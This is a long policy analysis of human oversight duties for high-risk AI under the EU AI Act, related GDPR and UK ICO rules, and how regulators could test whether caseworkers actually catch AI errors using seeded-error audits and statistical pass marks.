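Article 27 usually also requires public bodies that use high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how the deployer implements human oversight. Going by the text, a description is again enough. The European Union has asked its AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for AI, to produce a questionnaire template for the assessment.

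### Whether "effectively" demands results

Lawyers can read Articles 14 and 26(2) as duties to take certain steps or as duties to achieve a result. Under the first reading, a provider complies by designing the right features and a deployer by appointing trained people. Under the second, a regulator may ask whether the overseers catch errors.

The wording partly supports the view that steps are enough. Article 14 says that people "can" oversee the system, which describes a possibility, and that the system must "enable" them to do so. A provider cannot control whether a caseworker in another organisation is tired or has a quota to meet, so it would be odd to hold the provider liable for every error the caseworker misses.

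Deployers can make a similar argument, since Article 26(2) regulates whom they assign and Article 26(3) preserves their freedom to organise their own resources. They can also object that a fine for a low detection rate would be unfair when the law doesn't say what rate is high enough. This seems to me their best argument, and it applies to any figure a regulator might choose after the event.

The argument for requiring results starts with the word "effectively" in Article 14, which would add nothing if a manual, a warning and an override button were always enough. Article 26(2) also lists competence separately from training, and one of the two words would be redundant if a completed course proved both. Recital 91 says that overseers should have the necessary competence, "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy", which is close to the standard that the EU has now removed from Article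 4 for staff in general.

The 2026 amendment adds to this case. In it, the EU clarified that organisations need not guarantee anyone's level of literacy, but limited that disclaimer to "this obligation". It put no such disclaimer in Article 14 or 26(2). That doesn't prove much on its own, since the legislators may not have considered the question.

Article 9, on risk management, gets less attention. Providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they set in advance, and the testing must ensure that the systems meet the requirements of the same section of the Act, which includes Article 14. On a natural reading, a provider therefore has to test whether people can oversee its system, as well as whether the system is accurate. The provider may choose the threshold itself, which weakens the requirement but also answers part of the objection about fairness, because the provider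 knows the figure before being held to it.

The most plausible reading of Article 14 is that a provider should have to show that people like the intended overseers can catch errors using its screen and instructions, but should not have to answer for every deployer's staff. Under Article 26(2), the deployer needs some evidence of what its overseers can do. A professional qualification might count, although qualified doctors and radiologists missed many AI errors in the experiments. Testing the overseers on cases with known answers would give much better evidence.

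The Act does not set a required detection rate under either reading. But a regulator could criticise an office for not knowing whether its caseworkers catch errors, without deciding whether catching 70 or 90 percent of them is enough.

### The clause on automation bias

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe that this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the Act's legislative history to explain why it names only this one.

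Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as a duty to notify, adding a sentence about over-reliance to the manual and doing nothing more. They reject the defence that a provider only has to make awareness possible and that overseers decide what to do with the information, because Article 14 makes effectiveness the legal standard. They argue that the requirement of effective oversight becomes meaningless if nobody checks whether the measures made overseers aware.

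Their other main objection is that the clause binds providers, who control the screen and the instructions, while automation bias also depends on workload, accountability and the working environment, which deployers control. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore think lawyers should read Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that deployers have to address the causes within their control. They call this reading plausible rather than certain, because Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

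#### Proving that it happened

Suppose an AI wrongly recommends a refusal and a caseworker accepts it. The recommendation may have swayed the caseworker, but they may also have misread the payslip or been too tired to open it. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that one decision is rarely enough to establish a bias, which shows up only over many decisions. Recreating the work as an experiment afterwards would usually be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely instead on experts, who could review the warnings overseers received or look for suspiciously fast decisions in the logs.

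This would make the case depend on documents again. An expert can say that four seconds is too short to read a claim, but a review time of 40 seconds would prove very little either way.

Seeded errors would remove part of the difficulty, because the office would collect many decisions with known answers before any dispute began. To show that automation bias caused the misses, the office would also need to know how often caseworkers make the same mistakes without the AI's advice. But a regulator that relied on the general duty of effective oversight would not need to prove the cause. If caseworkers miss most wrongful refusals because the payslip is not on their screen, the design is inadequate even though automation bias is not the cause.

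Seeds are much less useful where people disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example from Langer and colleagues, in which the provider of a hiring system considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, though it would have passed if the system had selected one more woman. The deployer may reasonably consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio, so an overseer who approved the list has not clearly missed an error.

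#### The risk of too much suspicion

The clause mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may therefore design systems that encourage overseers to correct too much, for example by displaying doubts about every output. In signal detection terms, this would lower overseers' criterion for flagging an error without necessarily improving their sensitivity. The provider would look more compliant, while the deployer and the people affected would suffer the consequences of the false alarms.

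They suggest that the legislators may have accepted some human error in order to keep humans making the decisions. That may be defensible when a system recommends refusals, but it is less attractive when the system recommends paying, because a needless override leaves a family waiting for money.

Laux and Ruschemeier say that the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that legislators and standards bodies will want to require this for every high-risk system. More modestly, they propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research, perhaps with a checklist that psychologists have verified. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a similar tension, since checklists are simple but may not achieve the Act's purpose. A checklist is easier for a small company than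 testing its overseers, because the company can complete it in an afternoon.

#### Data protection law

Complying with the AI Act may not settle whether a human really made the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the agency's score determined the lender's decision, even though the lender formally had the final say.

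Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated under the GDPR even if the provider and deployer have met their oversight duties under the AI Act. A benefits office whose caseworkers almost always accept the system's recommendation could face the question of whether its decisions are automated. Training records could not settle this, because the answer depends on how much the recommendation determined the outcome. National law may still allow the automated decision if that law provides suitable safeguards.

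### Oversight rules that create false confidence

The legal scholar Ben Green makes a more basic criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found that they relied on people to provide oversight that the evidence suggested people mostly could not provide.

Green argues that such policies can do harm as well as fail to help. An agency that wants to use a faulty or controversial algorithm can point to the human who checks it, and the public may then accept a system it would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the person who gave the final approval, such as a caseworker who approved a wrongful refusal in 30 seconds.

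Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the justification.

The AI Act slightly resembles this, because public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. But they only have to describe their oversight, and nobody has to approve the system based on evidence that overseers catch its errors.

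The evidence has also become more mixed since Green wrote. The child-protection trial described earlier suggests that oversight doesn't always fail. This weakens Green's pessimism about human overseers, but it strengthens the case for asking each agency for evidence, since only some arrangements work. The criticism applies fully only if regulators accept records of activity as proof of effective oversight, because the Act would then give the public a reason to trust a safeguard that nobody had tested.

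### How compliance is checked

Before putting a high-risk system on the market, a provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14. Who does the checking depends on the type of system.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Benefits, hiring, credit, education and most other listed uses | The provider itself |
| Biometric systems | The provider itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications, otherwise an outside body |
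| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often an outside body |

For a self-assessment, the provider checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that it designed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity. The documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures that the system needs, test reports, and the metrics that the provider used to measure compliance. The results of a test with human overseers would fit naturally among the test reports and metrics, but the Act doesn't say that the provider has to include them.

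If the benefits system went through this process, the provider would describe a screen that shows the payslip, a manual that lists known errors, a warning about automation bias and an override button. It would compare the file with Article 14, find nothing missing and sign. The office would buy the system, train its caseworkers, appoint them as overseers and describe the arrangement in its impact assessment. Even if all the documents were accurate, the caseworkers could catch only 15 percent of undeclared second jobs, and neither organisation would know.

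The conformity assessment covers the system, not the caseworkers who use it. A national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, can investigate the office later. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale and evaluate whether they still comply. This monitoring could include data on how well overseers do in practice, if deployers collect and share it. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

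Self-assessment makes practical sense because thousands of systems may need an assessment and few outside bodies have the expertise to do one. An outside assessor who only read the same file would also add little. The main weakness is in the requirements for the file's contents, which depend heavily on technical standards.

### The draft standard on human oversight

A harmonised standard turns the Act's general requirements into more detailed technical ones. A provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence to the contrary. Following the standard is voluntary, but most companies have good reason to do it.

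The standard for oversight will be EN 18229-3, which is still a draft, as the prefix "pr" indicates. The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards organisation DIN, includes clauses called "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias". It is encouraging that testing has its own clause, but the title doesn't make clear whether the test is compulsory, whether it involves real overseers or only a review of the design, or what result would count as a pass. Both clauses and the start of the next fit on a single page, so they cannot be very detailed.

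The contents list also has a clause on the competency of manual reviewers, but only in the part on remote biometric identification. For other systems, it lists training material for overseers. The draft could still set competence requirements for these overseers under another heading. When oversight was still part of a broader draft, VDE expected the standard to cover how providers describe, in the instructions for use, the competence that overseers need.

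Even a demanding standard might do little to satisfy Article 26(2). According to *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body BSI, the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The presumption of conformity also concerns the system. A benefits office could buy a system that follows every clause and assign its oversight to someone who can't spot a misread payslip.

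DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. National standards bodies would normally then hold a formal vote on the final text. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organisations responsible, decided to skip that vote for delayed AI Act standards if the public enquiry has a positive outcome. They would then address the comments in the next version. The first published version might therefore leave the testing clause unchanged even if someone commented that it was too vague.

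Publishing a standard does not by itself create the presumption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. During that review, the Commission could ask whether the clause on testing would reveal an oversight arrangement that doesn't work.

Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the quality management standard EN 18286:2026 as published, while other AI Act standards are still under development. Providers can therefore follow a European standard for organising their compliance work, but they don't yet have one for checking whether people can oversee their systems.

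### Fines

The maximum fine depends on which article an organisation has breached.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| A provider's system does not meet Article 14 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| A deployer does not meet Article 26, including 26(2) | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover |
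| Article 4 | No specific amount in the Act's general list, so national rules decide |

For large companies, the higher of the two amounts applies. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €30 million for breaching Article 14. For small and medium-sized companies, and since July 2026 for somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the lower amount applies. A company with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000.

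The AI Office directly supervises some systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. Under the new rules, it can fine the companies behind these systems for breaching any provision that applies to them, including those missing from the general list of provisions that carry fines, such as Article 4 on AI literacy. A company could therefore face a large fine for doing nothing about AI literacy, but probably not for having staff who learned little.

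The benefits office may face no fine, because each country decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. An authority could still order it to correct its oversight. For a private deployer, good documentation helps even after a breach, since authorities setting a fine must consider the technical and organisational measures the deployer took. That is fair, but it also gives companies a reason to invest in measures that are easy to document.

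### When the duties begin, and what is still missing

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

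Many systems will have longer to comply. If a system is already in use on the date that applies to it, the duties begin only when its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A benefits office that starts using a system in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design therefore has until then, while a bank with an unchanged credit-scoring system has no final deadline.

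Some systems will be exempt from the duties. A provider can decide that a system for a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only checks decisions that people have already made. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on such a system too, and that the provider makes this judgement itself before the system goes on the market. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals, so many systems that assess benefit claims could not qualify.

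The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help organisations work out which systems are high-risk. They don't explain what effective oversight or necessary competence means. Bollard, King and colleagues noted in May, in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026), that guidance on the obligations themselves was still to come.

The 2026 amendment made that guidance more important for deployers. The Commission already had to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, including Article 14, and the amendment added Article 26. It set no deadline for these guidelines, but set one of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with product safety law. If the Commission's examples of competence are courses and job descriptions, most offices will collect those. If the examples include a test with known errors, an office with only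 a training record will find it harder to argue that the record is enough.

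## How a regulator could tell effective oversight from paperwork

If an inspector asks the benefits office whether its caseworkers catch the AI system's errors, the office will probably say yes and hand over a file. The harder it would be for an office with poor oversight to produce the same file, the more the file proves. The table ranks six kinds of evidence, starting with the easiest to produce.

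| Evidence | How an office with poor oversight could still produce it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training certificates | Copy a template and buy a course | Gaps on paper, such as nobody having authority to override |
| Logs of review times and overrides | Make caseworkers wait a minute and reject a few recommendations | Reviews too quick to be real |
| Re-review of past decisions | Give the job to colleagues who can see the first decision | Natural errors that reached claimants |
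| The office's own seeded tests | Plant easy errors or report only the good rounds | Detection and false-alarm rates for errors the office chose |
| Outside proficiency tests | Take special care with the test files | Whether caseworkers can find errors that somebody else chose |
| Covert tests by the authority | Find out about the test in advance | What caseworkers do on an ordinary day |

The order partly depends on who does the checking. If the authority's own experts redo a random sample of claims without seeing the AI's recommendation or the caseworker's decision, the result is harder to fake than that of the office's own seeded test.

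### Logs and re-reviews

Logs are more useful for detecting poor oversight than for confirming good oversight. Approvals every few seconds show that an office isn't reviewing decisions carefully, but plausible review times are weak evidence of careful review, because the software can produce them by disabling the approve button for the first minute.

Agreement rates are also hard to interpret. The EDPS's paper on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), describes an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 percent of cases. An override rate only puts an upper limit on the share of errors that overseers caught. The officers could have caught every error if the system was wrong in 5 percent of cases, but at most a quarter of them if it was wrong in 20 percent.

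According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Under that test, frequent agreement is a reason to ask for more evidence, which a reviewer of a very accurate system can still provide.

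Re-reviews measure errors in real claims. If experts redo 300 randomly chosen approved claims and find no errors, the authority can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of approved claims are wrong. A low error rate is good for claimants, but it doesn't show that the caseworkers contributed anything, because an AI system that gets 0.5 percent of claims wrong could easily produce the same result with nobody checking it.

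To measure oversight, the experts also have to redo claims that caseworkers flagged and work out how many recommendations were wrong. When errors are rare, that takes a very large sample. EDPS adds that sampling happens after the decision, when the harm may already have occurred, and can miss errors that affect small groups. It recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An authority that does this must weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling, or the office will look worse than it is.

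### Covert tests at US airports

US aviation security is a rare case in which a government body measured detection itself. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. They worked for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department. Three catches in 70 tests are compatible with a true detection rate of about 1 to 12 percent, so bad luck cannot explain the result.

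The TSA already had training records, scores from test images and covert tests run by its own staff. But the GAO's 2016 report on screener training found that screeners at some airports did worse when a contractor ran the covert tests than when local staff did. Local testers may have chosen easier tests, or screeners may have learned of the tests beforehand. Either way, the difference supports ranking an outsider's test above an organisation's own.

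The inspector general, John Roth, later told Congress that the testers were auditors without special training. He blamed equipment and procedures as well as human error. A covert test like this measures the whole checkpoint, so it can show that weapons get through but not whether a better scanner or a more alert screener would have stopped them. The tests also didn't measure false alarms.

The government quickly reassigned the TSA's acting head, and the agency retrained its screeners. When the inspector general tested checkpoints again in 2017, the failure rate was around 80 percent, according to ABC News. The two rounds may have differed in difficulty, so the change is only weak evidence of improvement. The GAO found that by September 2018 the TSA had not formally resolved any of the nine vulnerabilities it was tracking under a process it had set up in 2015.

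An authority that tests AI overseers should therefore set a deadline for corrections and then test again. It should also publish the overall results. The failure rates at airports became public through leaks, and there is a case for keeping them secret because a terrorist could use them, but that case is much weaker for a benefits office. A claimant who learned that caseworkers miss 40 percent of misread payslips would have a good reason to appeal, but could do little else with the information.

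### From checklists to experiments

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments.

In a simple audit, the auditor ticks off items such as whether the system has a stop button, whether the overseer is adequately trained and whether somebody has made the overseer aware of over-reliance. These items come almost directly from Article 14 of the AI Act. An auditor could add others, such as a maximum shift length, but it isn't obvious when the list would be complete.

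A more demanding approach is to have overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers could also compare designs, for example by giving overseers different kinds of explanation and seeing which helps most. Langer, Lazar and Baum think the main advantage of this approach is that it provides evidence that oversight works and information about how to improve it.

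Their main concern is cost. Someone with a background in psychology or human-computer interaction has to plan the study, run it and interpret the results. One study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion, and the organisation may have to repeat the work when the system or the staff change. Results may also not carry over to other settings, because a person supervising an autonomous vehicle needs to stay alert for hours, while a person overseeing a hiring system may need training in ethical reasoning. They suggest that requirements may therefore have to rest on meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies.

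This concern applies more to research on how to design oversight than to checking one office. Researchers need several careful experiments to find out whether explanations reduce automation bias in general. The benefits office only needs to know how many errors its own caseworkers catch on its own system. A seeded-error audit can measure that, whether or not the result would hold in a hospital.

Langer, Lazar and Baum propose combining the two approaches, for example by turning to an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. This is a practical way to save money, but an office with poor oversight and excellent paperwork would get a clear result from the checklist, so nobody would test it. To catch such offices, an authority could also test some at random and always test those where a missed error does the most harm.

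They also warn about explanations that organisations construct after the event. Without concrete standards, an organisation can tell an auditor that almost any arrangement is the best possible one. This is much harder for a provider or deployer that wrote down its expected detection rate before the test.

### UK guidance on meaningful human involvement

British organisations have a legal reason to say that a person reviews their AI's recommendations. Under *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Since 5 February 2026, people affected by significant solely automated decisions have had specific rights, such as the right to contest the decision. Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful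 human involvement, even when AI materially influences the outcome. An organisation that wrongly claims meaningful review therefore deprives people of those rights.

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites research in which 84 percent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67 percent said they did significant checking. These figures are self-reported, and the ICO's findings were different when it looked more closely at recruitment.

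For the report that includes the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the regulator talked to employers about their automated recruitment tools. Most thought the tools only supported hiring managers' decisions, but the evidence indicated that in practice the tools were making those decisions. Managers often did little with low-scoring candidates beyond confirming their rejection.

In one case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review all the scores but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. A regulator who checked only the manager's training certificate and the log of who clicked the button could conclude that a human made the decisions.

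The findings come from voluntary engagement with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. They can't show how common the problem is across the economy. Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator may be more careful than average.

#### The draft guidance

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is a draft chapter on automated decision-making. It gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The person should:

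- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system and its risks
- take into account the relevant data behind the decision

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because they leave some people's cases unreviewed. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved.

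The draft has strict criteria for whether a review takes place but none for how well it works. A caseworker who opens every file, considers the evidence and still misses most of the errors could satisfy all five points. This fits the draft's purpose of determining whether a human or a machine made the decision, but a regulator should not treat a pass as proof that the human improved the decision. The EDPS paper, by contrast, requires even "meaningful" oversight to improve the quality of decisions.

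The guidance is not final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) states that the previous version stays available until the new one is complete. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising published on 13 November, still describes its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice on the subject. The law firm Burges Salmon, in *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026), expected the code later that year.

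#### Mystery shopping

The ICO has already come close to recommending seeded errors. *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, suggests "mystery shopping exercises, where deliberately misleading information is provided". The end of the sentence is confusing because it says this happens "if the human disagrees with the AI". It probably means that the organisation supplies false information to see whether the reviewer disagrees, since the stated aim is to ensure that the reviewer's input is meaningful.

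Mystery shopping appears under "Options to consider". The stronger heading, "Ways to meet our expectations", covers training, manageable caseloads, a log of overrides with reasons, and tests with documented sample sizes and target accuracy rates. Those tests mostly measure the AI system's accuracy, so an organisation could follow all the main recommendations and know its system's error rate without knowing how often its reviewers notice the errors. Moving mystery shopping to the main list would fix much of this.

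### Spanish and EU advice

In its guide to human oversight, Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025) suggests a "forced error" mode that makes the AI system produce some wrong outputs so that the organisation can see whether its overseers notice. The provider builds the mode into the system, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training, then analyses the overseers' responses to judge how well they can monitor the system.

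One of the examples is nearly the same as the hypothetical benefits office. A system that awards aid proposes an amount that doesn't fit the family's income and needs. The official has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and give the correct range. Asking for the range is useful because it tests whether the official can correct an error as well as suspect one.

AESIA would allow the mode only in test environments, since a deliberate error in live work could lead to a real one. This is a reasonable precaution for a system that controls insulin doses, the guide's other example, but overseers will usually know they are being tested. A benefits office could avoid this problem by putting fictitious files in the normal queue.

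The guide's list of documents covers less than the test itself. For forced errors, it includes the provider's manuals describing the function, but not the deployer's results. An inspector who followed the list would learn that the system can test people, but not whether anyone had passed. The guide is not binding, and the version of 10 December 2025 was due for an update once the EU had amended the AI Act.

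EDPS calls for regular external audits of human oversight. Auditors should look at how far operators depend on the system, when they see its output, whether the screen supports them, and whether training and workplace culture encourage them to challenge it. An auditor could answer all of these useful questions without counting the errors operators catch. EDPS separately describes "awareness checkpoints", which include simulated anomalies and the test images that airports use. These checks provide data on operators' attention over time, which an external auditor could request. The paper offers no legal interpretation, so it doesn't settle what the AI Act requires.

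### Setting a pass mark

A regulator that asks for test results needs to decide which results are good enough. If it required caseworkers to catch 29 out of 29 seeded errors, the minimum for a claim of "at least 90 percent", about three out of four caseworkers who really catch 95 percent of errors would fail.

Larger tests can allow some misses without weakening the claim. In every row of this table, someone with a true detection rate of 90 percent or less has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. The last column assumes a caseworker sees four seeds a week.

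| Seeds | Misses allowed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 95% | Chance of passing with a true rate of 98% | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 56% | 7 weeks |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 77% | 12 weeks |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 88% | 15 weeks |
| 103 | 5 | 59% | 98% | 26 weeks |
| 167 | 10 | 78% | Over 99% | 42 weeks |
| 240 | 16 | 90% | Over 99% | 60 weeks |

A test that is fair to a caseworker who catches 95 percent of errors therefore takes more than a year, by which time the AI system may have changed. The regulator could instead lower the pass mark to 26 out of 29. That caseworker would then pass about 95 percent of the time, but 14 percent of caseworkers who catch only 80 percent of errors would pass too. A score of 26 supports only the claim that a caseworker catches at least 75 percent of errors. No pass mark avoids this trade-off, because 29 errors are too few to distinguish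 a caseworker who catches 90 percent from one who catches 95 percent.

#### Leaving room for "not sure"

Much of the unfairness comes from treating everyone who doesn't pass as a failure. A regulator using 61 seeds could instead set two limits. A caseworker who misses 2 or fewer has shown a detection rate of at least 90 percent. One who misses 11 or more has shown a rate below 90 percent, since someone at exactly 90 percent would miss that many less than 5 percent of the time. A result of 3 to 10 misses doesn't establish either.

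A caseworker with a true rate of 95 percent will fall in the middle group more often than not, and will almost never fail. One with a true rate of 70 percent will fail about 99 percent of the time. Caseworkers in the middle group can keep working while the office collects more seeds. The regulator has to set the rules for these extra rounds in advance, because each extra chance makes it easier to pass by luck.

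The test also needs a limit on false alarms. For example, if a caseworker wrongly flags no more than 5 of 208 correct recommendations, the result supports a claim that their false-alarm rate is at most 5 percent. A caseworker who wrongly flags 1.8 percent of correct recommendations would stay within the limit of 5 about four times in five. Caseworkers get through 208 claims in about a week, but experts still have to confirm that those recommendations are correct.

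#### Testing the office instead of the caseworker

Testing the whole office usually makes more sense for a regulator than testing individual caseworkers, because the AI Act places its duties on the deployer and a claimant can't choose who handles the claim. If 40 caseworkers each see six different seeded errors, the office has 240 results in under two weeks. If up to 16 misses are allowed, an office that catches 95 percent of errors has a 90 percent chance of passing.

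Six seeded errors are far too few to judge any one caseworker, but the combined results can show whether skill varies widely across the team. If all 40 caseworkers catch 90 percent of errors, on average fewer than one of them will miss three or more of the six. If five caseworkers miss that many, some are almost certainly much weaker than others, even if the office as a whole has passed. The authority can then tell the office to find out who needs help, since a manager is better suited to that task than an inspector.

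Small offices don't have this option. With two caseworkers, each would have to review 120 of the 240 seeds, which would take 30 weeks. A regulator could accept a lower level of confidence for these offices or combine results from several that use the same system. The combined results would help the regulator assess the system's screen and instructions, but they could hide one office where nobody checks anything.

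### Whether the AI Act allows such tests

Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the AI Act, can demand documents and data on compliance, carry out unannounced inspections and order an organisation to correct a breach. These powers come from the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which the Act extends to deployers as well as providers. Deployers of high-risk systems must also cooperate with the authorities. Once the duties apply, an inspector can therefore ask for the benefits office's logs and the results of any test it has run.

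It is less clear that an authority can order the office to run a test if it has never run one, because no provision expressly mentions testing a deployer's overseers. The authority could probably achieve the same result indirectly. If the office has no evidence that its overseers have the necessary competence, the authority can require it to correct the problem, and a test with known errors would be the obvious way to show that it had. The office might offer more certificates instead, and a court might have to decide whether they were enough.

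The 2019 regulation lets authorities obtain product samples under a cover identity. An authority could buy an AI system this way, recruit people similar to the system's intended overseers, and count how many errors they catch using the provider's screen and manual. This would directly test whether the provider's design allows effective oversight, without any deployer's cooperation.

But the power to buy samples doesn't clearly allow an inspector to send fictitious claims to a benefits office, and in some countries making a false claim could be an offence. It is safer to agree the test with the office's senior management and keep the timing and the files secret from the caseworkers. Managers could still warn the caseworkers, so the authority should agree only a long period, such as a year, and choose the dates itself.

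Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also ask the market surveillance authority to organise testing of a high-risk system "through technical means" if the documents on the system don't show whether it has led to a breach of those rights. The phrase fits a test of the software better than a test of its overseers, but excluding the overseers would make little sense when they are suspected of approving discriminatory recommendations.

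Data protection authorities can act without waiting for the AI Act. In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions and on informing people (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber had automatically deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud or with low ratings, without adequate human review (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber said it would appeal.

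The fine shows that neglecting human review can be very expensive, but not how an authority would handle a company whose employees look at every case and approve nearly all of them. A company that responded to the decision mainly by adding a person to click a button would satisfy the criticism as worded, but its drivers might be no better off.

### Objections to requiring tests

#### Cost for small firms

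Langer, Lazar and Baum worry that legal uncertainty will be hardest on small businesses without a compliance department, and that some may delay using AI because of it. Compulsory tests could make this worse. If writing and checking one seed takes two hours of expert time, a set of 240 would take 480 hours, far too many for a firm with two recruiters.

Most of the expert time goes into building the seeds, which firms using the same system can share. If the provider builds one set for 100 customers, it needs under five hours of expert time per customer. AESIA's forced-error mode would work this way. Shared seeds leak more easily, and the provider has a commercial interest in easy ones that make its product look safe, so the authority or an outside testing body should approve the set. A clear test might even reduce uncertainty for small firms, because they would know what they had to show.

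#### Employees' rights

Results that name individual caseworkers are personal data, and a manager could use them to discipline or dismiss people on very little evidence. Staff may also have collective rights. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say over technical systems that monitor employees' performance.

A regulator can avoid much of the conflict by asking for results without names, since it only needs to know how well the office does overall and how much results vary across the team. This doesn't fully protect people in very small teams, where a manager can guess who missed what. It also doesn't stop the office from keeping named results for itself, which a regulator could address by requiring an agreement with staff before testing begins.

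#### Gaming

An office that tests itself can also repeat the test until it gets the result it wants. A caseworker with a true detection rate of 90 percent has about a 5 percent chance of catching all 29 errors in a test of 29. If the office runs 20 such tests and reports only the best, the chance of at least one perfect score is 62 percent. The authority should therefore ask the office to register each test before it starts and to hand over every result.

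Seeds that are too easy are harder to identify from the records, but the authority can check for them by adding 20 seeds of its own to the office's next round. If caseworkers catch 95 percent of the office's seeds and only 10 of the authority's 20, the office's test is too easy, because catching 10 of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate of at most 73 percent. This check takes far fewer resources than running a full test from outside, and the possibility of it gives the office a reason to plant realistic errors.

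#### When nobody knows the right answer

Seeded errors are little help where experts disagree about the right answer. Langer, Lazar and Baum give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once.

An authority can still test consistency by preparing two copies of a file that differ only in the claimant's nationality, attaching the same recommendation to refuse, and giving the copies to different caseworkers. If caseworkers overturn the refusal for 40 percent of UK nationals and 20 percent of others across many such pairs, they are treating the groups differently, whatever the right decision was. Equal rates would not prove the decisions were fair, since caseworkers could be wrong equally often about both groups.

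For other matters of judgement, such as whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment, the authority may have to rely on weaker evidence. It can check whether caseworkers opened the relevant documents, recorded their own view before seeing the recommendation and gave a reason that fits the file. An office could pass all these checks and still make poor decisions. The authority should still test the checkable facts in a claim, even though judgement is hard to test.
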